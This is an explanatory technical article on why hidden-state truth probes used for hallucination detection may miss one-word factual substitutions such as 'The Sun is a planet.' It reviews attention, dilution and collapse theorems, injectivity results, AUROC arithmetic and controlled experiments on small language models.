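# Why hidden-state probes can miss small factual errors

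## Hidden-state probes and small factual substitutions

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to estimate whether the text the model is processing is true. Researchers build these probes mainly to catch hallucinations, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) describes as plausible but nonfactual output. Many probes use only the activations from the end of the text.

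*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) gives the example of "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", which differ in one word and end in the same full stop. A classifier that reads only the model's state at the full stop receives a few thousand numbers, not the word "planet" itself. It can separate the false sentence from the true one only if the model's earlier computation carried some effect of "planet" to the full stop.

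### How a changed word reaches the full stop

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. As Preiß (2025) explains in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, the model looks up a starting vector for each token (its embedding), adds information about the token's position in the text, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A hidden state is one token's vector after one layer. In a model with 32 layers, a sentence of six tokens yields 192 hidden states, and most probes use one of them.

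Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their transformed vectors to the token's own. Because attention never uses later tokens, the states at "The", "Sun", "is" and "a" in the Sun pair are identical in both sentences at every layer. The states at "star" and "planet" differ from the start. The full stop starts with the same embedding in both sentences, and its state diverges only as attention brings in information from the changed word. The displacement, δ, is the difference between the two final states.

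Something like this transport happens when a model recalls a fact. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers build up attributes of Obama at the tokens of his name, attention in the middle layers carries them to the last token, and the upper layers extract "Honolulu". Why a model would also compute whether a finished sentence is true is less obvious, since it is trained to predict the next token. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) suggests that truth helps to predict what follows. For example, a text that has just asserted that the Sun orbits the Earth is likely to continue by correcting the misconception.

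In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which hidden states affect whether LLaMA-2-13B labels a statement true. They gave the model two example statements labelled TRUE and FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which makes the statement true, and copied the hidden states from that run one at a time into the Chicago run. The model's answer moved towards TRUE when they copied states at the city's name, and also when they copied states at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the text is the same in both versions. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that these later states store the statement's truth. The labelled examples may have helped, because they make truth relevant to what comes next, but the hidden states for simple true and false statements also separated in plots made without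 the examples.

### The classifier

A linear probe computes

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* a vector of learned weights of the same length, *b* a constant, and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) train their baseline probe in the standard way. They run labelled answers through the model, save the state at a chosen layer and position, and fit the weights by logistic regression, which minimises −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], with *y* = 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one. The language model's parameters stay frozen.

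A minimal pair is a true and a false sentence that differ only in the substituted word. Subtracting their scores before the sigmoid cancels the constant, so the scores differ by exactly *w*·δ, where δ is the difference between the two hidden states. The probe therefore detects only the part of δ that lies along *w*. Its output *p* is also not necessarily a degree of belief. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that an output of 0.5 can mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe cannot separate anything in that region.

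Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, is the usual starting point for this work. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. For five of the topics, they made each false sentence by replacing a value in a table of facts with one from another row, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Most of the false sentences are therefore swaps, though some of the swapped values are long. One sentence says that the whale has a tubular snout and is good at digging up termites. SAPLMA is a small, nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. Its input is the hidden state at the final token from one layer of the language model. Later work, including *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) and *LUMOS* (2026), still uses SAPLMA with this input.

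Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on the hidden state at the final token, using five topics for training and a sixth for testing. Averaged over topics, the best layer reached 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50%. For LLaMA2-7b, accuracy was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell conjecture that the models' training data contained more about cities. The classifier caught many one-value swaps but also missed many.

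### Where to read, and whose text

A probe can read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers in mixed Hindi and English, uses this state to test whether the model already encodes a sign of a coming error. A probe there can estimate how likely the model is to fail on a question, but its estimate cannot depend on which answer the model then gives. If the model writes "star" on one run and "planet" on the next, the state before the answer is the same, so δ is exactly zero.

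Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read the hidden states at the answer tokens instead, which they define as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that means "Hartford". An error can also be confined to part of a word or number. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) notes that in "born in 2002", only the token "02" may be wrong, and scores the whole phrase by the token rated most likely to be wrong. The hidden state at an answer token differs between the members of a minimal pair, but partly because the words differ. When Marks and Tegmark read the last word of a statement rather than the punctuation after it, some of their plots grouped statements by whether they ended in "China", regardless of whether they were true.

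Probes commonly read the hidden state at the final token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that this token can attend to everything before it, but also reports that generated text often drifts or repeats itself towards the end, and that the last state reflects this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad object to the more basic assumption that the full stop in "Boston is in the US." preserves the whole signal from the place where the sentence became true.

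A probe can also use the average of the states over all tokens, which *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares with the last token's state. In the six-token Sun pair, four states are the same in both sentences, so the average moves by only one sixth of the combined change at the substituted word and the full stop. Over whole generated answers, though, averaging beat the single positions tried in *Grounding Probes* (2026) and *Confidently Wrong* (2026), perhaps because many later tokens carry some trace of an error.

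It also matters whether the model wrote the text itself. Azaria and Mitchell fed ready-made sentences to a model and recorded its hidden states (teacher forcing). Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, do the same with constructed wrong answers and treat the results as a reasonable surrogate for natural hallucinations. The same tokens in the same context produce the same states whoever chose them, but constructed errors can differ from the model's own. A random swap may put in a word that the model would almost never write, whereas a model's own error is usually a word to which it gave high probability. In Azaria and Mitchell's experiments with OPT-6.7b, the probe on the layer that did best on fed sentences was 71% accurate on those sentences and 60% accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written.

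A probe can use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. Mrykhin and Malykh found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but that the largest detector was typically the best for any given set of answers, whichever model wrote them.

### Measuring detection

Part of that fall in accuracy comes from the threshold. The classifier labelled about 70% of the generated sentences as true. At layer 28, its accuracy was 64% with a threshold of 0.5, and 71% when Azaria and Mitchell chose the threshold using a separate share of the sentences. Most studies therefore also report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting as one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect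 ranking gives 1.

Suppose a probe assigns these invented suspicion scores to three minimal pairs:

| Subject of the pair | True sentence | False sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Hydrogen | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chicago | 0.7 | 0.9 |

There are nine ways to match a false sentence with a true one. The false sentence about Chicago outscores all three true sentences, and the other two false sentences outscore two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies four of the six sentences correctly. Yet within every minimal pair, it scores the false sentence higher. Both Chicago sentences score high for some reason unrelated to truth, which lowers the AUROC because it also compares sentences about different subjects. A probe can therefore order every minimal pair correctly and still have a mediocre AUROC.

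AUROC also reveals leaks. Vicidomini notes that when both sentences end with a full stop, a probe on the raw embeddings must score 0.500, because no layer has yet moved any information from earlier words to that position. When he removed the full stop, so that the swapped word came last, the raw-embedding score averaged 0.534 over six models because the probe could use the identity of the words.

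### What counts as a substitution

A substitution is a factual error that replaces one name, object or number with another of the same kind and leaves the sentence grammatical and on topic. "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador", from the dataset of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, is an example. Their dataset also contains "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. A model has no facts to recall about either place, and the strangeness of the names may affect the hidden state, so a probe could flag the sentence without using any information about geography. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad class such sentences as neither true nor false, and report that models encode a signal for them distinct from the signals for true and false sentences.

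Irrelevant answers are easier to detect than wrong numbers. Yeats and colleagues built some wrong responses by altering a number and others by pairing a question with the answer to a different question. They scored both using simple statistics of the hidden states and attention weights, without training a probe. Across arithmetic, history and counting questions combined, two of the statistics reached AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 on irrelevant answers, but only 0.57 and 0.60 on wrong numbers, even for the largest errors. A detector's good score on a mixed collection of hallucinations may therefore come largely from cases like the irrelevant answers.

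Negation also changes the truth of a sentence, but "The Sun is not a star." adds a token and activates a separate feature in the model for the difference between affirming and denying. Vicidomini therefore swaps a content word instead. A probe can handle one kind of falsehood and fail on the other. SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it fails on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts.

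### Four possible causes of a miss

A probe applied at the full stop may give "The Sun is a planet." almost the same score as its true counterpart. One possible reason is that the displacement between their hidden states is small relative to the distances between other states. For example, a displacement of length 1 is small if the states of unrelated sentences lie 100 apart and large if they lie 2 apart. The probe can still detect a short displacement, because training can give its weight vector *w* large weights in the relevant direction. However, those weights also amplify any other variation in that direction, and the displacement has to stand out against it.

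Another explanation is that the state does change, but other variation hides the change. Yeats and colleagues found that their statistics varied more between subject areas than between right and wrong answers. They then compared each answer with copies of itself in which they had shifted the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction. This raised one statistic's AUROC for the mildest errors from 0.56 to 0.96, so the states did contain the information, at least for numerical answers whose position in the text is known. A trained probe often doesn't need this comparison. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the direction between the average factual and the average hallucinated state accounts for under 3% of the total variance, but a regularised linear probe on the full states still reached 0.952. Removing that direction cut detection to chance (0.499).

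The model may also never have worked out that the sentence is false. The two final states then differ because the words differ, but nothing in them marks which sentence is true, so retraining the probe cannot recover that judgement. Vicidomini measures a model's know-rate, the share of tested facts that it completes correctly by itself, and found 32% for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 prompts. This is a lower bound on what the model knows, since it may know a fact and still continue the prompt differently. A strong association between names can also lead to this outcome. A model that writes that Obama was born in Chicago draws on a real association between the two, and Cheang and colleagues argue that its hidden states then mainly reflect the recall of stored associations, whether or not the answer is true.

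The model may encode the truth while the probe has learned something else. In Marks and Tegmark's affirmative sentences about cities, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. In the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63. A probe trained only on the affirmative sentences could therefore do well by tracking how probable a sentence is, or how closely "Beijing" is associated with "China". It would then label a false sentence as true whenever the substituted name was closely associated with the rest of the sentence. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* raises the related concern that representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Better training data can help. Marks and Tegmark expect a probe to generalise better after training on both sets, because close association goes with truth in the affirmative sentences and with falsehood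 in the negated ones.

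## The theory of how far one changed word moves the final hidden state

A probe's chance of catching a changed word depends on how much the change shifts the probe's score and how much that score varies between other sentences. How far the final hidden state moves doesn't by itself determine either. Several theorems address this distance, and they seem at first to disagree. Some prove that one word's effect on the final state fades as a text grows, while another proves that two different texts almost never share a final state.

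### From displacement to detection

The difference in score within a minimal pair, *w*·δ, equals |*w*||δ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the displacement and the probe direction. Suppose that higher scores mean more suspicion. Let *m* be the average increase in score from the true sentence to the false one over many pairs, and let σ be the standard deviation of the scores among true sentences, assumed to be the same among false ones. The ratio

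*d′* = *m*/σ

measures how far apart the two groups of scores lie.

If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, AUROC depends only on *d′*. Draw one false and one true sentence at random. The difference between their scores has mean *m* and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of independent draws add. The false sentence therefore scores higher with probability

AUROC = Φ(*d′*/√2),

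where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Doubling the length of every hidden state doubles both *m* and σ and leaves *d′* unchanged.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take hidden states of length 100 and a substitution that adds a displacement of length 2 at right angles to the original state. The cosine of the angle between the two states is 100/√(100² + 2²), or 0.9998, so by this common measure of similarity they are nearly identical. A probe whose weight vector has length 1 could still do very well or very badly:

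| Displacement | Cosine between the two states | Spread of scores (σ) | *d′* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length 2, along the probe direction | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.998 |
| Length 2, along the probe direction | 0.9998 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| Length 20, at right angles to the probe direction | 0.98 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The displacement of length 20 is ten times as long, and this probe gets nothing from it.

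Training can improve on a probe that points along the average displacement. Suppose that the displacement has a component of 2 in a direction where states vary with a standard deviation of 4, and a component of 1 in another direction where they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that points along the displacement is affected by most of the variation in the first direction, and its AUROC is 0.67. The best linear probe puts most of its weight on the second direction and reaches 0.93. In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the states within each class and δ̄ is the average displacement, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ̄ (Fisher's linear discriminant), and they achieve *d′* = √(δ̄ᵀΣ⁻¹δ̄). This formula scales the displacement by the variation in each direction, so a small displacement can contribute more than a larger one if the states vary much less in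 its direction.

### Ranking pairs against one threshold for all topics

If the displacement in the second row of the table is exactly the same in every minimal pair, the false sentence always scores 2 points above its true partner. The probe then ranks every pair correctly, as in the earlier example of the Sun, hydrogen and Chicago. In practice, though, a detector normally has to classify a sentence without its partner. With equal numbers of true and false sentences, the best single threshold is halfway between the two average scores and classifies a share Φ(*d′*/2) of the sentences correctly. For *d′* = 0.5, that share is 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

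Differences between topics can produce such a spread. Suppose that true sentences about cities score −5 and false ones −3, while true sentences about chemical elements score 3 and false ones 5. True sentences then average −1 and false ones 1, each with a standard deviation of 4. A threshold at 0, halfway between the averages, labels every sentence about cities true and every sentence about elements false, so it gets half of them right. Separate thresholds of −4 for cities and 4 for elements would classify every sentence correctly, but setting them requires labelled sentences from each topic, and applying them requires a way to tell which topic a new sentence belongs to.

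Real displacements vary from pair to pair, so ranking within pairs is rarely perfect either. If the scores of the two partners have correlation ρ across pairs, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the probe ranks a share

Φ(*d′*/√(2(1 − ρ)))

of pairs correctly. With ρ = 0 this equals the AUROC. With ρ = 0.95 and *d′* = 0.5, it is 94%, against an AUROC of 0.64. The subject of the sentence affects both partners equally and cancels out, which is also why comparing an answer with edited versions of itself can help so much.

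### Dilution in long texts

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proves the theorem that most closely matches a one-word change. In a transformer reading a text of *n* symbols, replacing one symbol other than the last changes the activation at the last position by at most a constant divided by *n*. The constant depends on the model's weights, so for a given model, doubling the length of the text halves this limit. But in a recurrent network, which reads a text one symbol at a time and updates a single running state, one symbol can still substantially affect the final state of a very long text.

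The limit arises because attention takes a weighted average. A model computes a score for each token, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so the weights add up to 1. If all scores lie between −*B* and *B*, no weight can exceed *e*^(2*B*)/*n*. In the first layer, the changed word therefore moves the states of later tokens by an amount of order 1/*n*. In the next layer, the change reaches the full stop directly from the word, again with a weight of order 1/*n*, and indirectly through up to *n* other tokens. Each of those tokens has moved by only about 1/*n* and has a weight of about 1/*n*, so together they add another 1/*n*. With any fixed number of layers, the constant grows but the total change is still of order 1/*n*.

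For a short sentence, the constant matters more than the 1/*n*. With *B* = 5, *e*^(2*B*) is about 22,000, so in any text shorter than 22,000 tokens the limit on a single weight is above 1 and doesn't constrain it. If "planet" receives a score 10 points above every other token, it gets 99.98% of the attention in a six-token sentence and 96% among 1,000 tokens. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a small displacement in "The Sun is a planet." It is more relevant to an error near the start of a long generated answer, but even there a model can largely avoid dilution by concentrating its attention on the relevant word.

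A signal can also shrink but remain readable. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes a hand-built transformer that identifies the first symbol of a string. Its second layer attends mostly, but not entirely, to that symbol. The symbol remains readable because the values at all other positions are exactly zero, so they add nothing to the average. In the terms used above, *m* may fall as the string grows, but σ is zero. The paper explains that training is unlikely to find this solution, because randomly initialised embeddings leave some nonzero value in every dimension. The values at the other positions can then outweigh the value at the first.

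Two newer analyses study what happens as the context grows infinitely long. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) shows that the final hidden state comes to depend only on the current token, so every full stop would have the same state whatever came before it. The result assumes that the text and the hidden states at each layer behave like a random process with stable statistics, and a single sentence is far from the infinite limit. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) considers a passage repeated *N* times before a fixed ending, and shows that the state at the ending settles as *N* grows. This result only covers adding copies of the same passage, so a repeated passage that calls the Sun a star could still settle at a different state from one that calls it a planet.

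### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that repeating a text's last token changes the final hidden state in the last layer by an amount that shrinks to zero as the text grows. For example, a long string of 1s and the same string with one more 1 have nearly identical final states. They called this representational collapse. The theorem requires that the token vectors stay within a fixed bound and that the influence of positional information fades to zero with distance.

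The proof follows the last token through the layers. Both texts end in the same token, so its vector starts out the same in both, and only what attention adds to it can differ. Attention in the longer text averages over one extra token, but that token's weight tends to zero as the text grows. The two texts' weights on their shared tokens also converge, provided that positional information fades. The states entering the next layer are then almost equal, and the same argument applies there. If the texts ended in different tokens, the starting vectors would differ and could keep the final states apart.

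In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues measured the gap between the two final states as the largest difference in any coordinate. Once a string of ones reached about 50 digits, the gap was close to the smallest difference the number format can represent. The gap shrank more slowly when the earlier digits were random. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Ordinary prose is far less repetitive than a string of ones, so 50 tokens is a poor guide to the length at which the final states for prose would become nearly identical.

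Computers store numbers with finite precision, so they may round two states that differ by a billionth to the same values. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. If the state of length 100 in the earlier example has 4,096 coordinates of equal size, each is about 1.56. A displacement of length 2, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by 0.031, or four of these steps, so the two states remain distinct after rounding even though their cosine is 0.9998. A displacement a tenth as long would change each coordinate by less than half a step, and rounding would leave many coordinates unchanged.

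The collapse theorem compares texts of different lengths that end in a repeated token, so it does not cover the Sun pair, where one word in the middle changes and the length stays the same. The same paper contains a more general bound on how sensitive the final state is to each input token. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each route that information can take from the token to the end, moving forwards or staying in place at each layer, and then adds up the results for all routes. In a 32-layer model, a word immediately before the full stop has 32 such routes and a word five places before it has 376,992. More routes do not guarantee a larger effect, because many have tiny weights and the bound is only an upper limit. The bound also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any change in where the model attends when "planet" replaces "star".

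### Attention to the first token

Many attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, give most of their weight to the first token of the text, which is often a special start marker with no meaning of its own. In Llama 3.1 405B, the first token receives almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn this habit to prevent over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the states of different tokens too similar. In one head they examined in Gemma 7B, the start marker contributed a very short vector, so attending to it left the other states almost unchanged. This head attended to the start marker by default but switched sharply to an apostrophe when one came just before the current token.

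This habit also limits how far the effect of a changed word can spread. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. When the researchers removed the start marker, the change altered the states of other tokens much more. A small shift in the final hidden state may therefore be partly due to this learned habit, in addition to the unavoidable effects of averaging.

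Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for factual errors. First, removing the start marker can damage a model that relies on it. In small models that the team trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and similar damage might explain some of the extra spread in Gemma. Second, the team chose "greatest" and "best" as a small perturbation, and the two words mean nearly the same thing here. A head that normally attends to the start marker could still respond strongly to a mismatch such as "Sun" and "planet", as the apostrophe head does to its own trigger.

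Larger models in the Llama 3.1 family rely more on the first token. The share of heads that give it an average weight of at least 0.8 is 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. This does not necessarily make substitutions harder to detect in larger models, because less mixing shrinks the effect of every word on the full stop, and *d′* depends on the ratio of the changed word's effect to that of the other words.

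### Different texts almost never share a final state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the function from text to final hidden state is almost surely injective, meaning that no two texts produce the same state. The proof covers transformers that are built from smooth (real-analytic) functions, start with random weights and train for any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. All 18 current models the team surveyed use activation functions of this kind.

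For two fixed texts, the squared distance between their final states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution hits with probability zero. One choice of weights that gives the two texts different final states is enough to rule out the first case. If the texts first differ at "star" and "planet", one can set an attention head so that the full stop attends almost entirely to that word. Random starting weights therefore almost surely give two distinct states. The last step of the proof is to show that gradient descent almost surely never moves the weights into the set where the distance is zero.

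Injectivity is compatible with representational collapse because it doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between states. Two states can be distinct at every length and still approach each other, just as 1/*n* is never zero but approaches zero as *n* grows. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. The distance between states in real models therefore has to be measured.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found no two identical. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in a few newlines at the end, much like the repeated last token in the collapse theorem. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance rose with length for short prompts and then levelled off. Those prompts were mostly natural text and code, whereas the fastest collapse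 in Gemma came from repeated digits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), which studies similar distances, cautions that its findings should be read with its mix of prompts in mind.

Nikolaou and colleagues also built prompts designed to give the same next word. One set asked for translations into French and differed only in the delimiter between the English and French words, such as an arrow or a colon. A second set placed 10,000 different 50-token prefixes before the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The smallest distances between final-token states in the last layer were:

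| Model | Prompts that differ only in the delimiter | Different prefixes, same ending |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 18.9 |

The prompts in the delimiter test end with the delimiter itself, so the measured states belong to different tokens and would differ even if attention carried nothing from earlier in the text. The delimiter also changes in each worked example. The fox prompts share a final token, as the Sun pair does, but their whole prefix differs. Neither test measures how replacing one word changes the hidden state at an unchanged full stop. The figures also come without a measure of spread, so they cannot be converted to *d′*. Phi-4-mini's distances may be larger only because its vectors are longer.

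When Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of three models in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, the smallest distance between final hidden states grew in every case, by a factor of 1.5 to 5. Barbero and colleagues had expected lower precision to hasten collapse. The results don't directly contradict that expectation, because Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights rather than the hidden states, and their prompts were not long strings of repeated tokens.

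Injectivity can also fail because two words have exactly the same embedding, in which case swapping them changes nothing in the model. Rare words and numbers may come close to this. *TIDE* (2026) compares the states of pairs of tokens placed in the same sentence templates in a small Llama model, and finds that the states of some number tokens remain close even in the last layer. It attributes such closeness to poorly trained embeddings. The paper compares states at the swapped tokens, but if two numbers are nearly indistinguishable there, attention has little difference to carry to the full stop.

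### Why distinct states need not separate true from false

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information is not the reason a probe fails. This holds for information about the text, since the final state in principle determines whether the sentence contained "star" or "planet". But whether the sentence is true also depends on facts about the Sun, which injectivity does not supply. The theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which gives the two Sun sentences different final states before it has learned anything about the Sun.

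Suppose the state at the full stop were the sum of one vector for the subject and another for the category. The four sentences "The Sun is a star.", "The Earth is a planet.", "The Sun is a planet." and "The Earth is a star." can then all have distinct states, and someone who knew the vectors could recover every word. But replacing "star" with "planet" adds the same displacement for both subjects, even though it makes the sentence about the Sun false and the sentence about the Earth true. A linear probe's score therefore changes by the same amount in the same direction in both cases, and any such probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on these four sentences.

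To help a linear probe, the model has to compute something that depends on the combination of subject and category. For example, it might add an extra vector whenever the two match a fact it has learned. That vector could be short compared with the vectors for the words and still allow accurate detection, if little else varies along its direction.

A nonlinear probe such as SAPLMA could learn to classify the four sentences from the words alone. Its facts about the Sun and the Earth would then come from its training labels, and it would have no basis for judging a sentence about Sirius. Linear probes can also fit their training data without detecting truth. A linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels, even random ones, for up to 4,097 states, as long as the states do not line up in some special way. Distinct states make this kind of fit easier. Only a test on subjects absent from the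 training data can show whether a probe has found anything about truth.

Even when a single hidden state contains the information, extracting it can be hard. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed 20-token prompts perfectly from GPT-2 Small, but their algorithm uses the hidden state at every position and recovers one token at a time. They leave efficient recovery from the final state alone to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to approximately rebuild a text from a single last-token state in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. On ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, the decoder scored about 0.60 for 8-token texts and 0.36 for 64-token texts. Its scores for topic and meaning fell more slowly as texts got longer. Such a decoder could preserve the topic of a sentence about the Sun and still lose the word that makes it false. A truth probe has an easier task because it only has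 to produce one number, not recover the wording.

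## Controlled tests with sentences that differ in one word

In July 2026, Vicidomini, an independent researcher, published the most direct test of truth probes on one-word substitutions. He ran the sentence pairs through 14 models with about 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and read the hidden state at the full stop. The results may not carry over to much larger models.

### Why the sentences end in a full stop

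Most of the sentences come from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each prompt with a true answer and a plausible false one. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong is", with "Korean" as the true answer and "French" as the false one. Because the answer comes last, a probe on the final token of an unpunctuated sentence could score above chance by learning which words tend to be true answers. Adding a full stop removes this advantage from the raw embeddings, lowering AUROC from an average of 0.534 to 0.500.

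Leaving out the full stop distorted the later layers more. Vicidomini scored sentences with an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the state, and also along a single axis. This axis is the unit vector *v* that maximises the sum of (*v*·δ)² over the training pairs, where δ is the displacement. Swapping the labels within a pair reverses the sign of δ but leaves the square unchanged, so the labels only determine which end of the axis means "true". With the full stop, the full probe's AUROC exceeded the axis's by 0.094 on average. Without it, the gap shrank to 0.016, and in one model the axis did better. Vicidomini attributes the axis's strong performance without the full stop to the identity of the substituted word, rather than to a single direction holding almost all the information about truth.

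In later layers, the hidden state at the full stop can still contain the identity of the substituted word. The full stop comes immediately after that word in these sentences, and attention can copy a trace of "French" to it as easily as it can carry a judgement that the sentence is false. If "English" is more often a true answer than a false one in the training pairs, a probe could learn to treat traces of "English" as evidence that a sentence is true. The score of 0.534 suggests that word identity gives the single axis only a small advantage. A stricter baseline would train a full probe on only the embeddings of the substituted words.

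*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) traces the hidden states for correct and incorrect continuations through six models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. The states rotate away from each other in the middle layers, which looks like the model rejecting the wrong answer. Marín cautions that the model may instead be adjusting to whatever token it processes, and that only a control with random tokens could separate the two explanations.

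### Familiar and obscure facts

Vicidomini reports the fullest results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers in which the axis worked best at layer 16:

| Test set | Pairs | AUROC, full probe | AUROC, single axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.989 | 0.938 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.854 | 0.792 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.841 | 0.638 |

The familiar facts are capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to make models repeat misconceptions. Vicidomini put both sentences of a pair in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe couldn't benefit from the topic. Vicidomini also reran the axis analysis on the familiar facts 200 times with the labels randomly swapped within pairs. The best layer's score averaged 0.588 across these reruns, which shows how much picking the best of many layers can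 inflate a score, but no rerun reached 0.938.

In short sentences about well-known facts, changing one word leaves a difference that a probe can detect in the hidden state at the full stop. The probe is much less useful on the CounterFact sentences, where its AUROC is 0.854. If the scores are roughly normal, the best single threshold would classify about 77% of the CounterFact sentences correctly, compared with 95% of those about well-known facts.

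Adding TruthfulQA barely affected the full probe but lowered the axis's score by 0.154. Different kinds of fact evidently shift the hidden state in different directions, so one direction can't capture them all. The axis also isn't adjusted for how much unrelated sentences vary along it, while a trained probe can take that variation into account.

### What the know-rate can explain

CounterFact covers facts such as a product's manufacturer or an athlete's position, and many of its subjects are obscure. To measure the know-rate, the share of facts that a model completes correctly, Vicidomini had the model generate up to eight tokens after each prompt, always choosing the most probable one. He counted a fact as known if the true answer appeared at the start of the output or after a space. The resulting 32% for Qwen2.5-1.5B may leave out facts that the model has learned, but may also include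 lucky guesses, because a model that gives everyone's mother tongue as English will often be right.

Ignorance of the facts is an obvious explanation for the lower scores on CounterFact, but the know-rate is too low to account for scores as high as 0.854. Suppose that the probe gets no information from the 68% of facts that the model fails to complete. If we draw one false and one true sentence at random, both come from this group with probability 0.68², or 0.46, and the probe then ranks them correctly only half the time. Even if it ranks every other combination correctly, its AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.46/2, or 0.77. The table applies the same calculation to eight of the 14 models:

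| Model | Know-rate | Highest possible AUROC if the probe works only on completed facts | Full probe | Single axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-1b | 26% | 0.73 | 0.806 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.74 | 0.762 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.77 | 0.854 | 0.792 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33% | 0.78 | 0.644 | 0.616 |
| Gemma-2-2b, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.78 | 0.883 | 0.876 |
| Phi-2 | 38% | 0.81 | 0.759 | 0.694 |
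| Qwen2.5-3B | 38% | 0.81 | 0.882 | 0.831 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.83 | 0.903 | 0.785 |

The full probe exceeds this limit in 12 of the 14 models (all except OLMo-2-1B and Phi-2). Those 12 models may recognise a true answer that they don't produce unprompted. The probes may also rely on something other than truth, such as which words are usually correct. The know-rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

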